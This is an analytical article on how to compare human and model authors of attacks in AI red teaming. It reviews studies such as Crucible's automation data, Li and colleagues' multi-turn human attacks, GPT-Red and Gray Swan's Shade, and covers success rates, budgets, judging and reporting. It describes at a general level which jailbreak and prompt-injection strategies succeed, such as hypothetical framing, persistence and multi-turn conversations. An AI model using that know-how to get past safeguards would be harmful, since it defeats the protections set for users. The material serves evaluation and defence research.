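An attacker can also have a high success rate with a narrow range of attacks. In Tava's experiment, the models' attacks became less varied as they became more successful, and shifted towards hypothetical framing. Changes in attack length accounted for part of the measured loss of variety, but some remained after a correction for length. GPT-Red's training included many defenders to prevent this sort of narrowing. Still, its 84% success rate does not show whether it would have found any attacks that worked for people in the other 16% of cases.

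### Automation on the Crucible platform

Crucible is a free platform, run by the security company Dreadnode, where users attack protected language models, usually to extract hidden text. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Rob Mulla and colleagues at Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of user-challenge pairs when they automated some of their work, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

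The same records could yield several other headline figures. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. About 59% of users solved at least one challenge, and at least seven people solved each of the 30 challenges.

"Automated" describes how users sent their attacks, not who wrote them. One user might write a script that works through variations on their own idea, while another might ask a chatbot for attacks and paste them in by hand. The study therefore does not compare human authors with model authors. In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the user also worked by hand in some sessions. These pairs counted as automated even if an attack sent by hand solved the challenge. Users succeeded in 63.1% of these mixed pairs and 76.9% of the fully automated ones.

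Users also chose whether to automate, and few did. The study's summary gives the figure as 5.2% of users, but this appears to be the share of pairs, since 347 is 5.2% of the roughly 6,630 pairs in the data. Elsewhere the study estimates that 3% to 5% of users automated. These users may have been more determined and more skilled, so they might have done better than average by hand too.

Mulla and colleagues point out two other ways this choice affects the results. A user who can solve a challenge by hand in a few minutes has no reason to write a script, so many quick successes count as manual. Users do have a reason to automate hard challenges. Both effects would tend to lower the automated success rate relative to the manual one, so the true benefit of automation could be larger than it looks. The first effect also helps explain why successful users who worked by hand were typically about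 five times as fast as those who automated.

Overall, the choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by its number of automated pairs gives about 48%, almost the same as the unweighted manual rate of 47.6%. Automated users therefore faced a mix of challenges about as hard as the mix manual users faced. They may still have been better attackers or tried harder.

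On two challenges, nobody who worked only by hand succeeded, but about half of those who automated did. This may be a real advantage of automation, but the numbers are small, with about 17 people working only by hand on one challenge and about four on the other.

Users did not report whether they had automated their attacks, so the researchers inferred it. They divided each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests or more than 40 in a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer requests. They trained a classifier on these labels and 159 that they assigned by hand, and it relied most heavily on the number of requests. Two language models then examined the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious, and a session was labelled automated if either model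 judged it to be. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881, so the labels are quite uncertain. Mulla and colleagues think their method probably mislabels some manual sessions as automated.

The labels depend on the number of attempts, so a session counts as automated partly because the user persisted. Someone who gives up after five attempts counts as a manual failure, even if they would have automated later. The average automated session had 472.5 attempts and the average manual session had 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, whether sent by hand or by a program, users would succeed in 1.6% of sessions with eight attempts and 61% of sessions with 472.

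One user solved a challenge with a script on the 614th request, after trying many small variations. Mulla and colleagues believe that someone working by hand would have given up after a few dozen. If so, the script's main advantage was persistence, which is a benefit of automation, but a person with a strong enough reason to continue might have got the same result.

### Experts and single-turn attacks in 2024

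In a 2024 comparison by Li and colleagues, human red-teamers did better than automated attacks. Against LAT, a defence that trains a model to withstand interference with its internal activity, experienced red-teamers succeeded on 75.4% of harmful requests, while the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 5.8%.

The human red-teamers could converse with the target over several turns, while each automated attack had only one. Of the red-teamers' successful attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. The study did not test single-turn human attacks or multi-turn automated attacks. Li and colleagues considered including Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, but its code was not available at the time.

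Much of the human lead could have come from the longer conversations. About 8.4% of the successful human attacks took one turn. If these were spread evenly across the defences, people beat LAT in a single turn on about 6% of requests, close to the 5.8% for the best automated attack. This rough estimate is a minimum, because people would surely have done better if the researchers had asked them to succeed in one turn.

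The human and automated attackers also worked under different limits. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, could send unlimited messages, and could choose among three settings for the randomness of the target's replies. A second person tried the request only if the first had partly succeeded, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The automated attacks ran with their default settings, which limit steps or computing power instead of time. Two of them could use the target's internal workings, which the human red-teamers could not see.

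Li and colleagues counted successes more strictly for people than for automated attacks, so judging probably does not explain the human lead. They describe the human figures as conservative, but warn against treating the study as a direct contest or as proof that human red teaming is better.

Another part of the study tested a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit, let them choose which of 43 questions to attack, and ended the work after 240 hours in total. The average was more than five hours per question. The human success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. Extending the time is sensible for a team trying to find weaknesses, but it means that the human success rate depended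 partly on when the researchers stopped.

The red-teamers were also learning throughout the study. In comments collected afterwards, some described carrying tactics from one defence to the next. One had often used a trick against another defence, CYGNET, found that it almost never worked against LAT, and came up with a replacement. A defence that people attack late in a study may look weaker than it would have at the start, because its attackers have had more practice.

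### Tries, memory and feedback

Several studies from the second half of 2026 control these conditions more closely, but they compare machines with other machines. To control for practice, *ACEA* (2026), an arena for automated attackers and defences, erases the attacker's memory of past strategies before each new pairing of a defence and a target, then gives it 30 rounds to learn. This prevents the order of the pairings from affecting the results, but it cannot be done with human red-teamers.

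The type of feedback attackers receive also affects their success. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), researchers from the University of Illinois and Capital One had the target explain why each attack had failed, and a separate model wrote the next attack. These attacks succeeded 63.2% of the time across several kinds of agent. Removing the target's reasoning from the feedback lowered attack success by 6% to 17%. Most participants in Gray Swan's competition had no comparable help. Each attack gave the agent only one turn, so participants could not ask it what had gone wrong, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

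Extra attempts also raise attackers' success rates substantially on real benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against one model on a Gray Swan benchmark 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. A tester could not have predicted the second rate from the first. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The lower actual rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

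### Which differences come from the author?

The table lists the main comparisons, including the contest Nasr and colleagues ran between a crowd and a search attacker.

| Author | Knowledge | Tries | Feedback | Unit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in OpenAI's comparison | Conversation and goal, but not the model's name | No fixed number | Live replies and verdicts | Probably single attacks | 13% |
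| GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's comparison | Scenario and goal | One | None | Test cases | About the same as people |
| GPT-Red in OpenAI's comparison | Scenario and goal | Many queries | Replies and other data from the target | Test cases | 84% |
| Crucible users working by hand | Outside view of the target | 8 per session on average | Live replies | User and challenge pairs | 47.6% |
| Crucible users with automation | Outside view of the target | 472.5 per session on average | Live replies | User and challenge pairs | 69.5% |
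| Human experts, Li and colleagues | Outside view of the target | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Replies over many turns | Requests | 51.7% to 87.9% |
| Six automated attacks combined, Li and colleagues | Internal view for two of the six | Default settings | Depends on the method | Requests | 8.3% to 68.3% on three defences |
| Crowd, Nasr and colleagues | Not told about defences | Up to about 500 people | Live replies and verdicts | Scenarios | 100% |
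| Search attacker, Nasr and colleagues | Sometimes more than the crowd | Up to 800 queries | Replies and scores | Scenarios | 69% |

None of the gaps between people and machines in the table can be attributed to authorship alone. In the study by Li and colleagues, the human and machine attacks also differed in the number of turns. Nasr and colleagues compared a large crowd with a single run of a program. On Crucible, people were behind the attacks on both sides. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red had special training and access to the target, and the human figure probably measures something different.

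The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 shows most clearly that results depend on who writes the attacks. Both attacked the same target in the same scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of queries. Because both are models, this result shows the value of training an attacker but doesn't show how machines compare with people.

OpenAI's results also suggest that access to the target can matter more than the choice between a person and a general-purpose model. Nobody gave skilled people the same access, number of tries and tools as GPT-Red, so its lead under equal conditions is unknown. Large differences between individual attackers make that lead harder to estimate.

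## How to design a fair comparison of authors

A fair comparison gives human and model authors the same scenarios, information and access to the target. It also includes several authors of each kind, because a single team or model may be unusually good or bad. None of the comparisons of people and machines described so far did both. Testers need to settle most of the design before anyone writes an attack.

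### Stating the question and fixing the scenarios

Testers should start by writing down the rate they want to measure, specifying what the author knows, the limits on time and queries, and how success is counted. For example, it might be the share of 40 scenarios in which an author who has read a description of the defence causes the harmful action at least once, with 30 minutes and 200 queries per scenario.

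Someone other than the authors should choose the scenarios and write the rule for success, since authors who pick their own goals may pick easy ones. All authors should attack the same scenarios, which also makes the comparison more precise. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, gave four models the same 120 prompts, so differences between prompts did not add noise to the comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, attributes about a quarter of the variation in its results to differences between the papers. Red-team scenarios also vary a lot in difficulty, and comparing authors within each scenario removes much of that variation.

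A defence can make some scenarios impossible for an attacker to complete. The Protect AI filter sometimes deleted the secret that an attacker was trying to steal, because it mistook the secret for an attack. Nasr and colleagues excluded those scenarios from the attack success rates for this filter but kept them for the other defences, so the rates with and without the filter cover slightly different scenarios. Testers should decide in advance whether to drop impossible scenarios or count them as wins for the defence, and apply the same rule to every version of the target.

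Instructions can also affect how often attacks succeed, so people and models should get the same goal, definition of harm, examples and list of forbidden actions, though they may need them in different formats. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones and 19.2% with long ones. Naming a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31).

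### Crossing author, knowledge and access

A crossed design tests every combination of the factors that earlier studies let vary together. Two types of author, two levels of knowledge and two kinds of access give eight conditions for the defended target. The undefended target adds only four more, because it has no defence to describe and so the level of knowledge does not vary.

| Target | What the author knows | One attempt | Repeated queries |
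|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | No defence to describe | Human, model | Human, model |
| With the defence | Blind | Human, model | Human, model |
| With the defence | Informed | Human, model | Human, model |

Testers can then compare conditions that differ in only one factor. Comparing people who have read a description of the defence with people who haven't shows how much the description helps people, and the same comparison for models shows how much it helps models. The two results together would show whether a human expert or a capable model makes better use of a private design, which existing experiments have not settled.

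Each human author should be either blind to the defence or informed about it throughout, because people cannot forget what they have read. A model can work in both conditions because it can start afresh each time. Informed authors should know when the defence is off, or they may waste effort on evading it.

An author's first try in a longer campaign does not show what they would do with only one attempt, because an author with 200 queries may use the first few to explore. Repeated access also gives authors two advantages over a single attempt, extra tries and feedback from the replies. To separate their effects, testers can add authors who make the same number of tries without seeing any replies, as Wallace and colleagues did with models.

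If a tester cannot run all twelve conditions, it is better to drop a factor than to use very few authors in each condition. A tester interested in the worst case could keep only informed authors who can make repeated queries, and still include the undefended target.

### Tries, hours or money

People and models spend very different amounts of time and money on each try. Suppose a human expert costs $100 an hour and makes 20 tries an hour, while a model makes 2,000 tries an hour at two cents each. In five hours, the human makes 100 tries for $500. The tester would give the model 100 tries to match the number of tries, 10,000 to match the hours, or 25,000 to match the spending.

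| Matched on | Model's tries | Model's time | Model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries | 100 | 3 minutes | $2 |
| Hours | 10,000 | 5 hours | $200 |
| Money | 25,000 | 12.5 hours | $500 |

The best resource to match is the one that limits the attackers or testers in question. Matching the number of tries makes sense if a service blocks accounts after a few suspicious requests. It also comes closest to comparing the quality of individual attacks, although it ignores the thinking that people do between tries. Matching hours makes the most sense for a team with a release date. Matching spending is usually best for deciding whom to hire, and it also suits attackers who can pay for either people or computing power.

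Since these choices can produce different winners, testers should pick one in advance, record all three and report success as a curve over budget. A curve can show, for example, that people lead after ten tries but the model leads after 1,000. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports such curves for security agents over dollars, tokens (the units of text that models process) and tool calls. It also replays completed runs with a cap of $0.80 each, counting only what the agent achieved before reaching the cap. This saves the cost of new runs, but an agent told of the limit in advance might have worked differently.

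When a comparison plots attack success against the number of queries, the count for a human crowd should include every participant's queries. Nasr and colleagues plotted success this way and described the human crowd as more efficient than their search attacker, but they appear to have counted queries per participant. If so, 50 queries on the human curve could mean as many as 25,000 by the whole crowd of about 500 people.

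Averages over successful attacks can also mislead, because they exclude scenarios that the attacker never broke. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search attacker broke 75% of scenarios without an added defence and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. But its median number of queries to a first success also fell, from 58 to 38, so judging by the median alone would make the model seem easier to break with the defence. With Spotlighting, the reported median was 73.5 queries, although the attacker broke only 47% of scenarios. The median over all scenarios would be above the 800-query limit.

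The budget should include preparation. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) reports the human and machine effort spent on a privacy test of anonymised search data. The testers spent 283 hours, including 98 on strategy and planning, and used 591 million tokens. Each success took 3.0 hours of human work if planning is counted and 2.0 if it is not. In a red-team comparison, the hours that engineers spend designing a model's instructions and tools should likewise count towards the model's budget.

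### Testing without the defence

Each group of authors should also attack the target with the defence off. Consider a model and a human team with these success rates.

| Author | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 6% | 90% |
| Human team | 30% | 9% | 70% |

The defence removed 90% of the model's success but only 70% of the humans', so a developer who tested only with the model would overestimate how much the defence helps against people like these. With only the defended rates, 6% for the model and 9% for the humans, a reader would see two fairly similar authors and miss that the model was twice as successful as the humans without the defence.

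If the model had also succeeded only 6% of the time without the defence, its success rate against the defence would be the same, but the defence would not have reduced it.

Testers should decide in advance how to measure the reduction in attack success, because different measures can give different results. If a defence cuts one author's success rate from 60% to 18% and another's from 30% to 9%, both rates fall by 70%, but the first falls by 42 percentage points and the second by 21.

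The undefended rate is most useful when it is well away from 0% and 100%. A defence cannot lower a rate that is already 0%, like that of the static template against GPT-5 Mini. If two strong attackers both reach 100%, their rates don't show any difference between them, although a curve over budget may show that one reached 100% on a smaller budget.

Tests on undefended systems also help researchers interpret failed attacks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends a positive control, which tests the same attack procedure on a system known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. A failed campaign is good evidence of safety only if the procedure usually breaks unsafe systems and rarely breaks acceptably safe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one failure cuts the odds that the target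 is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5.

The undefended target is a convenient positive control, but it tests only part of what an author needs to do. An author that can break the undefended model may still be unable to find a flaw in the defence. Testers could check for this by including a version of the defence with a deliberate flaw.

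### Counting authors instead of attacks

Suppose ten people write 50 attacks each, and 10% of the 500 attacks succeed. If the attacks were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. But one person's attacks tend to have similar chances of success because they come from the same skills and habits.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to several texts by one person. For authors who each write m attacks, with a within-author correlation of ρ,

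design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If m is 50 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 500 attacks then carry about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 6.4 points.

Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between authors when the average success rate is 10%. Their underlying rates would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, so some authors would almost never succeed and others would succeed more than a fifth of the time. Differences of this size are plausible, given that the isiZulu authors in Marx and Dunaiski's study had success rates from 29% to 79%.

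The table shows the effect of using more authors or more attacks, keeping the correlation at 0.1 and the success rate at 10%.

| Authors | Attacks each | Total attacks | Equivalent independent attacks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 85 | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 98 | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 263 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 357 | 3.1 points |

Collecting ten times as many attacks from the same ten authors would add very little precision. Even an unlimited number from them would be only as informative as 100 independent attacks. Having 50 authors write the original 500 attacks would nearly halve the margin of error.

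Clustering also weakens the conclusion about the defence that removed 90% of the model's success and 70% of the humans'. The humans kept 30% of their success and the model 10%, a ratio of three. Suppose each of the four success rates came from 500 attacks by ten different authors. If the attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio would run from about 1.9 to 4.8. With a design effect of 5.9, it would run from about 1.0 to 9.4, so the defence might have worked equally well against both.

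*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in benchmarks that rank models. The models worked through scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and take actions, and each benchmark covered only two or three scaffolds. Some models did better with one scaffold than another. Even unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

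The same mathematics applies to authors. Let T be the variance in robustness between targets and I the variance that comes from particular authors doing unusually well or badly against particular targets. With k authors and unlimited attacks, the reliability of a ranking of targets cannot exceed

T ÷ (T + I/k).

If T and I are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one author and 0.8 with four.

What counts as one author depends on the claim the comparison is meant to support. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Similarly, a company comparing its own red team with one particular model needs only repeated campaigns by each, but a claim about people and models in general requires several human teams and several model families. Ten colleagues do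 not count as ten independent authors because they share tactics, and neither do ten prompts for the same model. Even different models from one developer probably share training data.

Repeated queries are even less independent than separate attacks by one author. If an expert sends 100 queries, each based on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when results in the same group tend to move together. If an author's attacks always succeeded or failed together, the method would treat them as a single observation, but it is unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups and warns that, with 11 to 20, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of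 the time.

Most testers can't recruit 50 teams and may need a simpler analysis. They can calculate one success rate for each human team and model family, then count how many ways of relabelling the authors would give a gap between humans and models at least as large as the one observed. With three teams and three families, there are only 20 ways to label three of the six as human. Even if every team beat every family, the two-sided p-value would be 2 in 20, or 10%, which is above the usual 5% threshold however many attacks each author writes. With four of each, the lowest possible value is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, so four teams and four families are a bare minimum for this test.

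With more authors, testers can use a logistic mixed model to estimate the effects of author type, knowledge, access and defence together. Feffer and colleagues used such a model to allow for differences between targets, kinds of harm and sets of instructions. A comparison of authors would also need to allow for differences between individual authors and scenarios.

### Assignment, judging and records

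Testers cannot randomly assign an author to be a person or a model, but they can randomise almost everything else. They should randomise which authors learn about the defence, which scenarios each author attacks with the defence on, and the order of the scenarios. The order matters because people learn as they go. All authors should also spend similar effort on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues thought their comparison with individual participants would have been more reliable if each person had made the same number of attempts on every scenario.

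Because author type is not randomly assigned, the result depends heavily on recruitment. Comparing hobbyists with a model specially trained to attack mostly shows the value of training. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

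The judge should not know who wrote an attack. Hiding the author's name may not be enough, because an attack's style can reveal who wrote it. Where possible, the judge should see only the scenario, the target's actions and its reply. For *SynChain* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, human reviewers checked 100 runs using the task description, the log, the final response and any files the agent produced, without seeing the original labels or the automatic judge's verdicts. They agreed with the automatic judge on 96 runs, and the other four were false positives.

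Testers should also estimate the judge's errors separately for each author. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful reply reversed the verdicts of general language models used as judges 57% to 100% of the time. Adding just one sentence of refusal at the start reversed them in 39% to 88% of cases. An author whose attacks tend to produce harmful replies with disclaimers could therefore get too little credit.

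An audit needs to include apparent failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of apparent successes that are real. This removes false positives but cannot recover successes the judge missed, which matter a great deal when the success rate is low. Suppose the judge reports that 6% of attacks succeeded, and reviewers find no mistakes in a random sample of 50 apparent failures. The 95% upper limit on the share of apparent failures that were really successes is still about 6%, so the true success rate could be nearly 12%.

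The judge should also come from a different model family than the attack authors and the target. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, use separate models to attack, respond and judge, partly so that no model scores its own attacks. Three judges vote on each reply. They did not test whether using separate models reduces bias.

The developer should use nothing from at least one human team and one model family when training the target, tuning the defence or choosing the scenarios. If the developer held out only some of an author's attacks, the target would still be trained on that author's tactics.

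Finally, testers should log every attempt, including failures, with its author, scenario, time, cost, full text, reply and verdict. They need the failed attempts to calculate rates, draw budget curves and audit the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many problems with a comparison cannot be corrected later without very detailed records. They had to run their own experiments because earlier researchers had not logged enough data.

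### Estimating what both authors missed

Human and model authors may find different weaknesses, and evaluators can use the overlap between their findings to estimate roughly how many both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how biologists catch and tag some animals, release them and later catch a second group. If many animals in the second group have tags, the population is probably small.

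Suppose a human team finds 40 weaknesses and a model finds 60, with 24 in common. The model found 24 of the human team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the weaknesses, its 60 findings imply a total of 100. In general,

estimated total = (human findings × model findings) ÷ shared findings.

The estimated total here is 40 × 60 ÷ 24 = 100 weaknesses. Together, the two authors found 76 (40 + 60 − 24), so about 24 remain undiscovered.

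This estimate assumes that the authors search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, and both authors tend to find those. Their findings then overlap heavily even if many difficult weaknesses remain undiscovered, so the estimated total is too low.

For example, suppose the target has 40 easy weaknesses and 200 hard ones. Each author finds 75% of the easy ones. The human team finds 5% of the hard ones and the model finds 15%. On average, the human team will find 40 weaknesses, the model will find 60 and they will share 24, as before. The formula still gives 100, but the true total is 240, and the authors have missed 164 weaknesses instead of 24. A standard 95% interval for the original estimate runs from about 80 to 120, far below the true total.

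The estimate can also be too high. If people and models specialise in different kinds of attack, they will share few findings even when little remains to be found. Testers also have to decide when two findings are the same weakness. If they counted 12 of the 24 shared weaknesses as different, the estimated total would double to 200. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for software bugs found by fuzzing (feeding a program many automatically generated inputs). It is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and the samples are not independent.

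Software engineers have long used capture-recapture in inspections, where several people check a document or program for faults. Researchers introduced it in 1992, according to Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that its assumptions do not fully hold and that it underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

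Most of the evaluations in the 2004 review recommend a version of the formula that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of faults that only one or a few inspectors found. With two authors, however, it offers little protection. In the example, its simplest form gives a total of 102, almost the same as the basic formula gives. Testers therefore need several teams and model families for this estimate too, and should treat the result as a probable minimum.

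Testers can instead estimate the chance that the next test reveals a new weakness. The Good-Turing estimator, which *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing, divides the number of weaknesses seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 weaknesses have each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new one is about 1.2%.

A tester who keeps checking this figure and stops when it looks low may stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method requires independent sessions, drawn either from the mix of tasks people will use the system for or from a different mix with a known relationship to it. One attacker's successive tries are not independent, because each depends on the last. The limit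 also covers only the kinds of session in the test, so a new kind of author could still find a new failure soon after testing ends.

### A reporting checklist

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing guidance, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, that covers how to document and report red-team findings. Kaur has already proposed a detailed template for reporting tests that find no failures, and one of Kaur's examples shows why exact counts matter. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt from Claude 2 and reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that caused a failure, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

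A report comparing authors should state:

- the rate the testers wanted to estimate, the attackers it represents and the rule for success
- the target's version and settings, and which defences were on
- the number of human teams, people and model families, how the testers recruited or chose them, and whether any had contributed to the target's training
- what each author knew, the full instructions and the feedback (if the instructions are too risky to publish, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing features such as their length, examples and definitions of harm)
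- the tries, hours and money each author used, including preparation, with success shown as a curve over budget
- successes and attempts for every author and condition, with and without the defence
- a margin of error that accounts for differences between authors, and the estimated within-author correlation
- who or what judged the attacks, what the judge could see, and its error rates for each type of author
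- any scenarios, attacks or authors that the testers left out, and why
- how many weaknesses each author found, how many they shared, and how the testers decided that two findings were the same

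## Costs, independence and current practice

Few developers can afford to compare attacks from four human teams and four model families. Developers choose who writes their attacks by price, by how far they trust the writers with an unreleased model, and by whether outsiders will believe the results. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI, a newer developer, all use both people and models to write attacks.

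### Money, time and repetition

People write attacks slowly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an internal campaign of just over 2,000 attempts in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour, against Beam, the company's first model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Claude Fable 5.1, worked faster. It sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, although a single attempt may take many requests.

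Automated attackers make far more attempts than people do. Gray Swan trains one called Shade, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 for each version of a model. At 21 attempts an hour, people would need about 380 hours to make that many. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* generated hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful goals.

The prizes in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest came to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success. These figures exclude the organisers' costs and the time of participants who won nothing. Anthropic's crowdworkers earned about $1.50 to $1.90 per attack in 2022. Experts cost much more. Reflection used two outside contractors for red teaming, Handshake for 1,000 hours and Mercor for 500. At the $100 an hour assumed in the earlier example, those 1,500 hours would cost $150,000.

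Much of the cost of each automated attempt is computing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) lists the model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At those prices, an attempt in which the target reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 would cost 30 cents, so 8,000 attempts would cost $2,400, plus the cost of running the attacker. Training a specialised attacker is far more expensive, but a developer that can't train one can hire Gray Swan to run Shade.

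Automated tests are also easier to repeat. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let Claude reason before answering, and Anthropic could publish results with the correct setting in its next system card. To repeat a human contest after a similar mistake, the organisers would have to find new participants or accept that the old ones had already practised.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to run OpenAI's kind of external red teaming at scale. They recommend turning human attacks into automated tests, which spreads the cost over many later models. Like any other saved attacks, those tests become less useful over time.

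### Secrecy, exposure and early access

A new jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks. In a contest, the participant who found it, the organisers and often several companies know about it. A developer that runs its own automated attacker can keep the attacks in-house, but it has to guard the attacker too, since anyone who stole it could generate more attacks.

Ahmad and colleagues warn that writing attacks can also cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, because it involves thinking like an adversary and reading harmful material. They call for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Automation reduces this exposure but does not end it. At Reflection, staff still read the harmful replies that its automated attackers obtain.

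Testers who see a model early can influence how the developer trains it, but their findings may be out of date by the time of release. Ahmad and colleagues note that only the released product has all its protections, including the monitoring that leads to bans, and by then the public is already using it. An in-house automated attacker can test every version in between. Outsiders can too, if the developer lets them. Reflection, for example, had both its contractors and Shade test Beam throughout development.

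### Outside and human are different things

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish external red teams from human red teams, though people often treat them as the same thing. In current practice, both internal and external teams use attacks written by humans and attacks written by language models.

| | People write the attacks | A model writes the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the test | Reflection's safety team | OpenAI's GPT-Red; Anthropic's "rewind-attacker" |
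| Outsiders run the test | Trajectory Labs; contest participants | Gray Swan's Shade |

Rewind-attacker is a language model that lacks the usual safety training and plays the role of a human red-teamer. It can query the target up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation when an approach fails.

Using outsiders to write attacks addresses the worry that a developer will go easy on its own product. But if the developer replaces its own staff with an outside company's model, the tests may become more likely to miss attacks that a person would think of.

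Outsiders can also be less independent than they seem. Reflection trained Beam on failures that contractors from Handshake and Mercor had found in earlier rounds. The same two companies also supplied some of the human-written conversations in Reflection's own safety test. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests in that test, the highest rate among the open-weight (publicly downloadable) models compared. Different people may have worked on the training and the test, but if the companies recruit and instruct their writers in similar ways, Beam had an advantage over the other models.

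### How outside testers lose independence

Developers usually choose their own outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues observe that testers often have their own research or business interests and can gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early. A tester who values that advantage has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Payment also affects how hard testers try. A contractor paid by the hour earns the same whether or not an attack works. A prize rewards success but also encourages participants to look for the easiest target. Gray Swan has mixed incentives, since developers pay for its tests but its reputation depends on finding weaknesses. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to run Shade and is co-sponsoring Gray Swan's latest public contest, a three-week bug bounty on prompt injection.

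Limited access can restrict an outside test even when the testers are free to report whatever they find. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires external evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In Shade's coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests. None of the attacks in those 369 succeeded, but the sample is small and the classifier had already screened it. The test shows what users of the product would face, but it provides very little evidence of how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks on its own.

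OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute much deeper access in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists access to prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. The company also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The Institute used manual and automated attacks to produce more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing.

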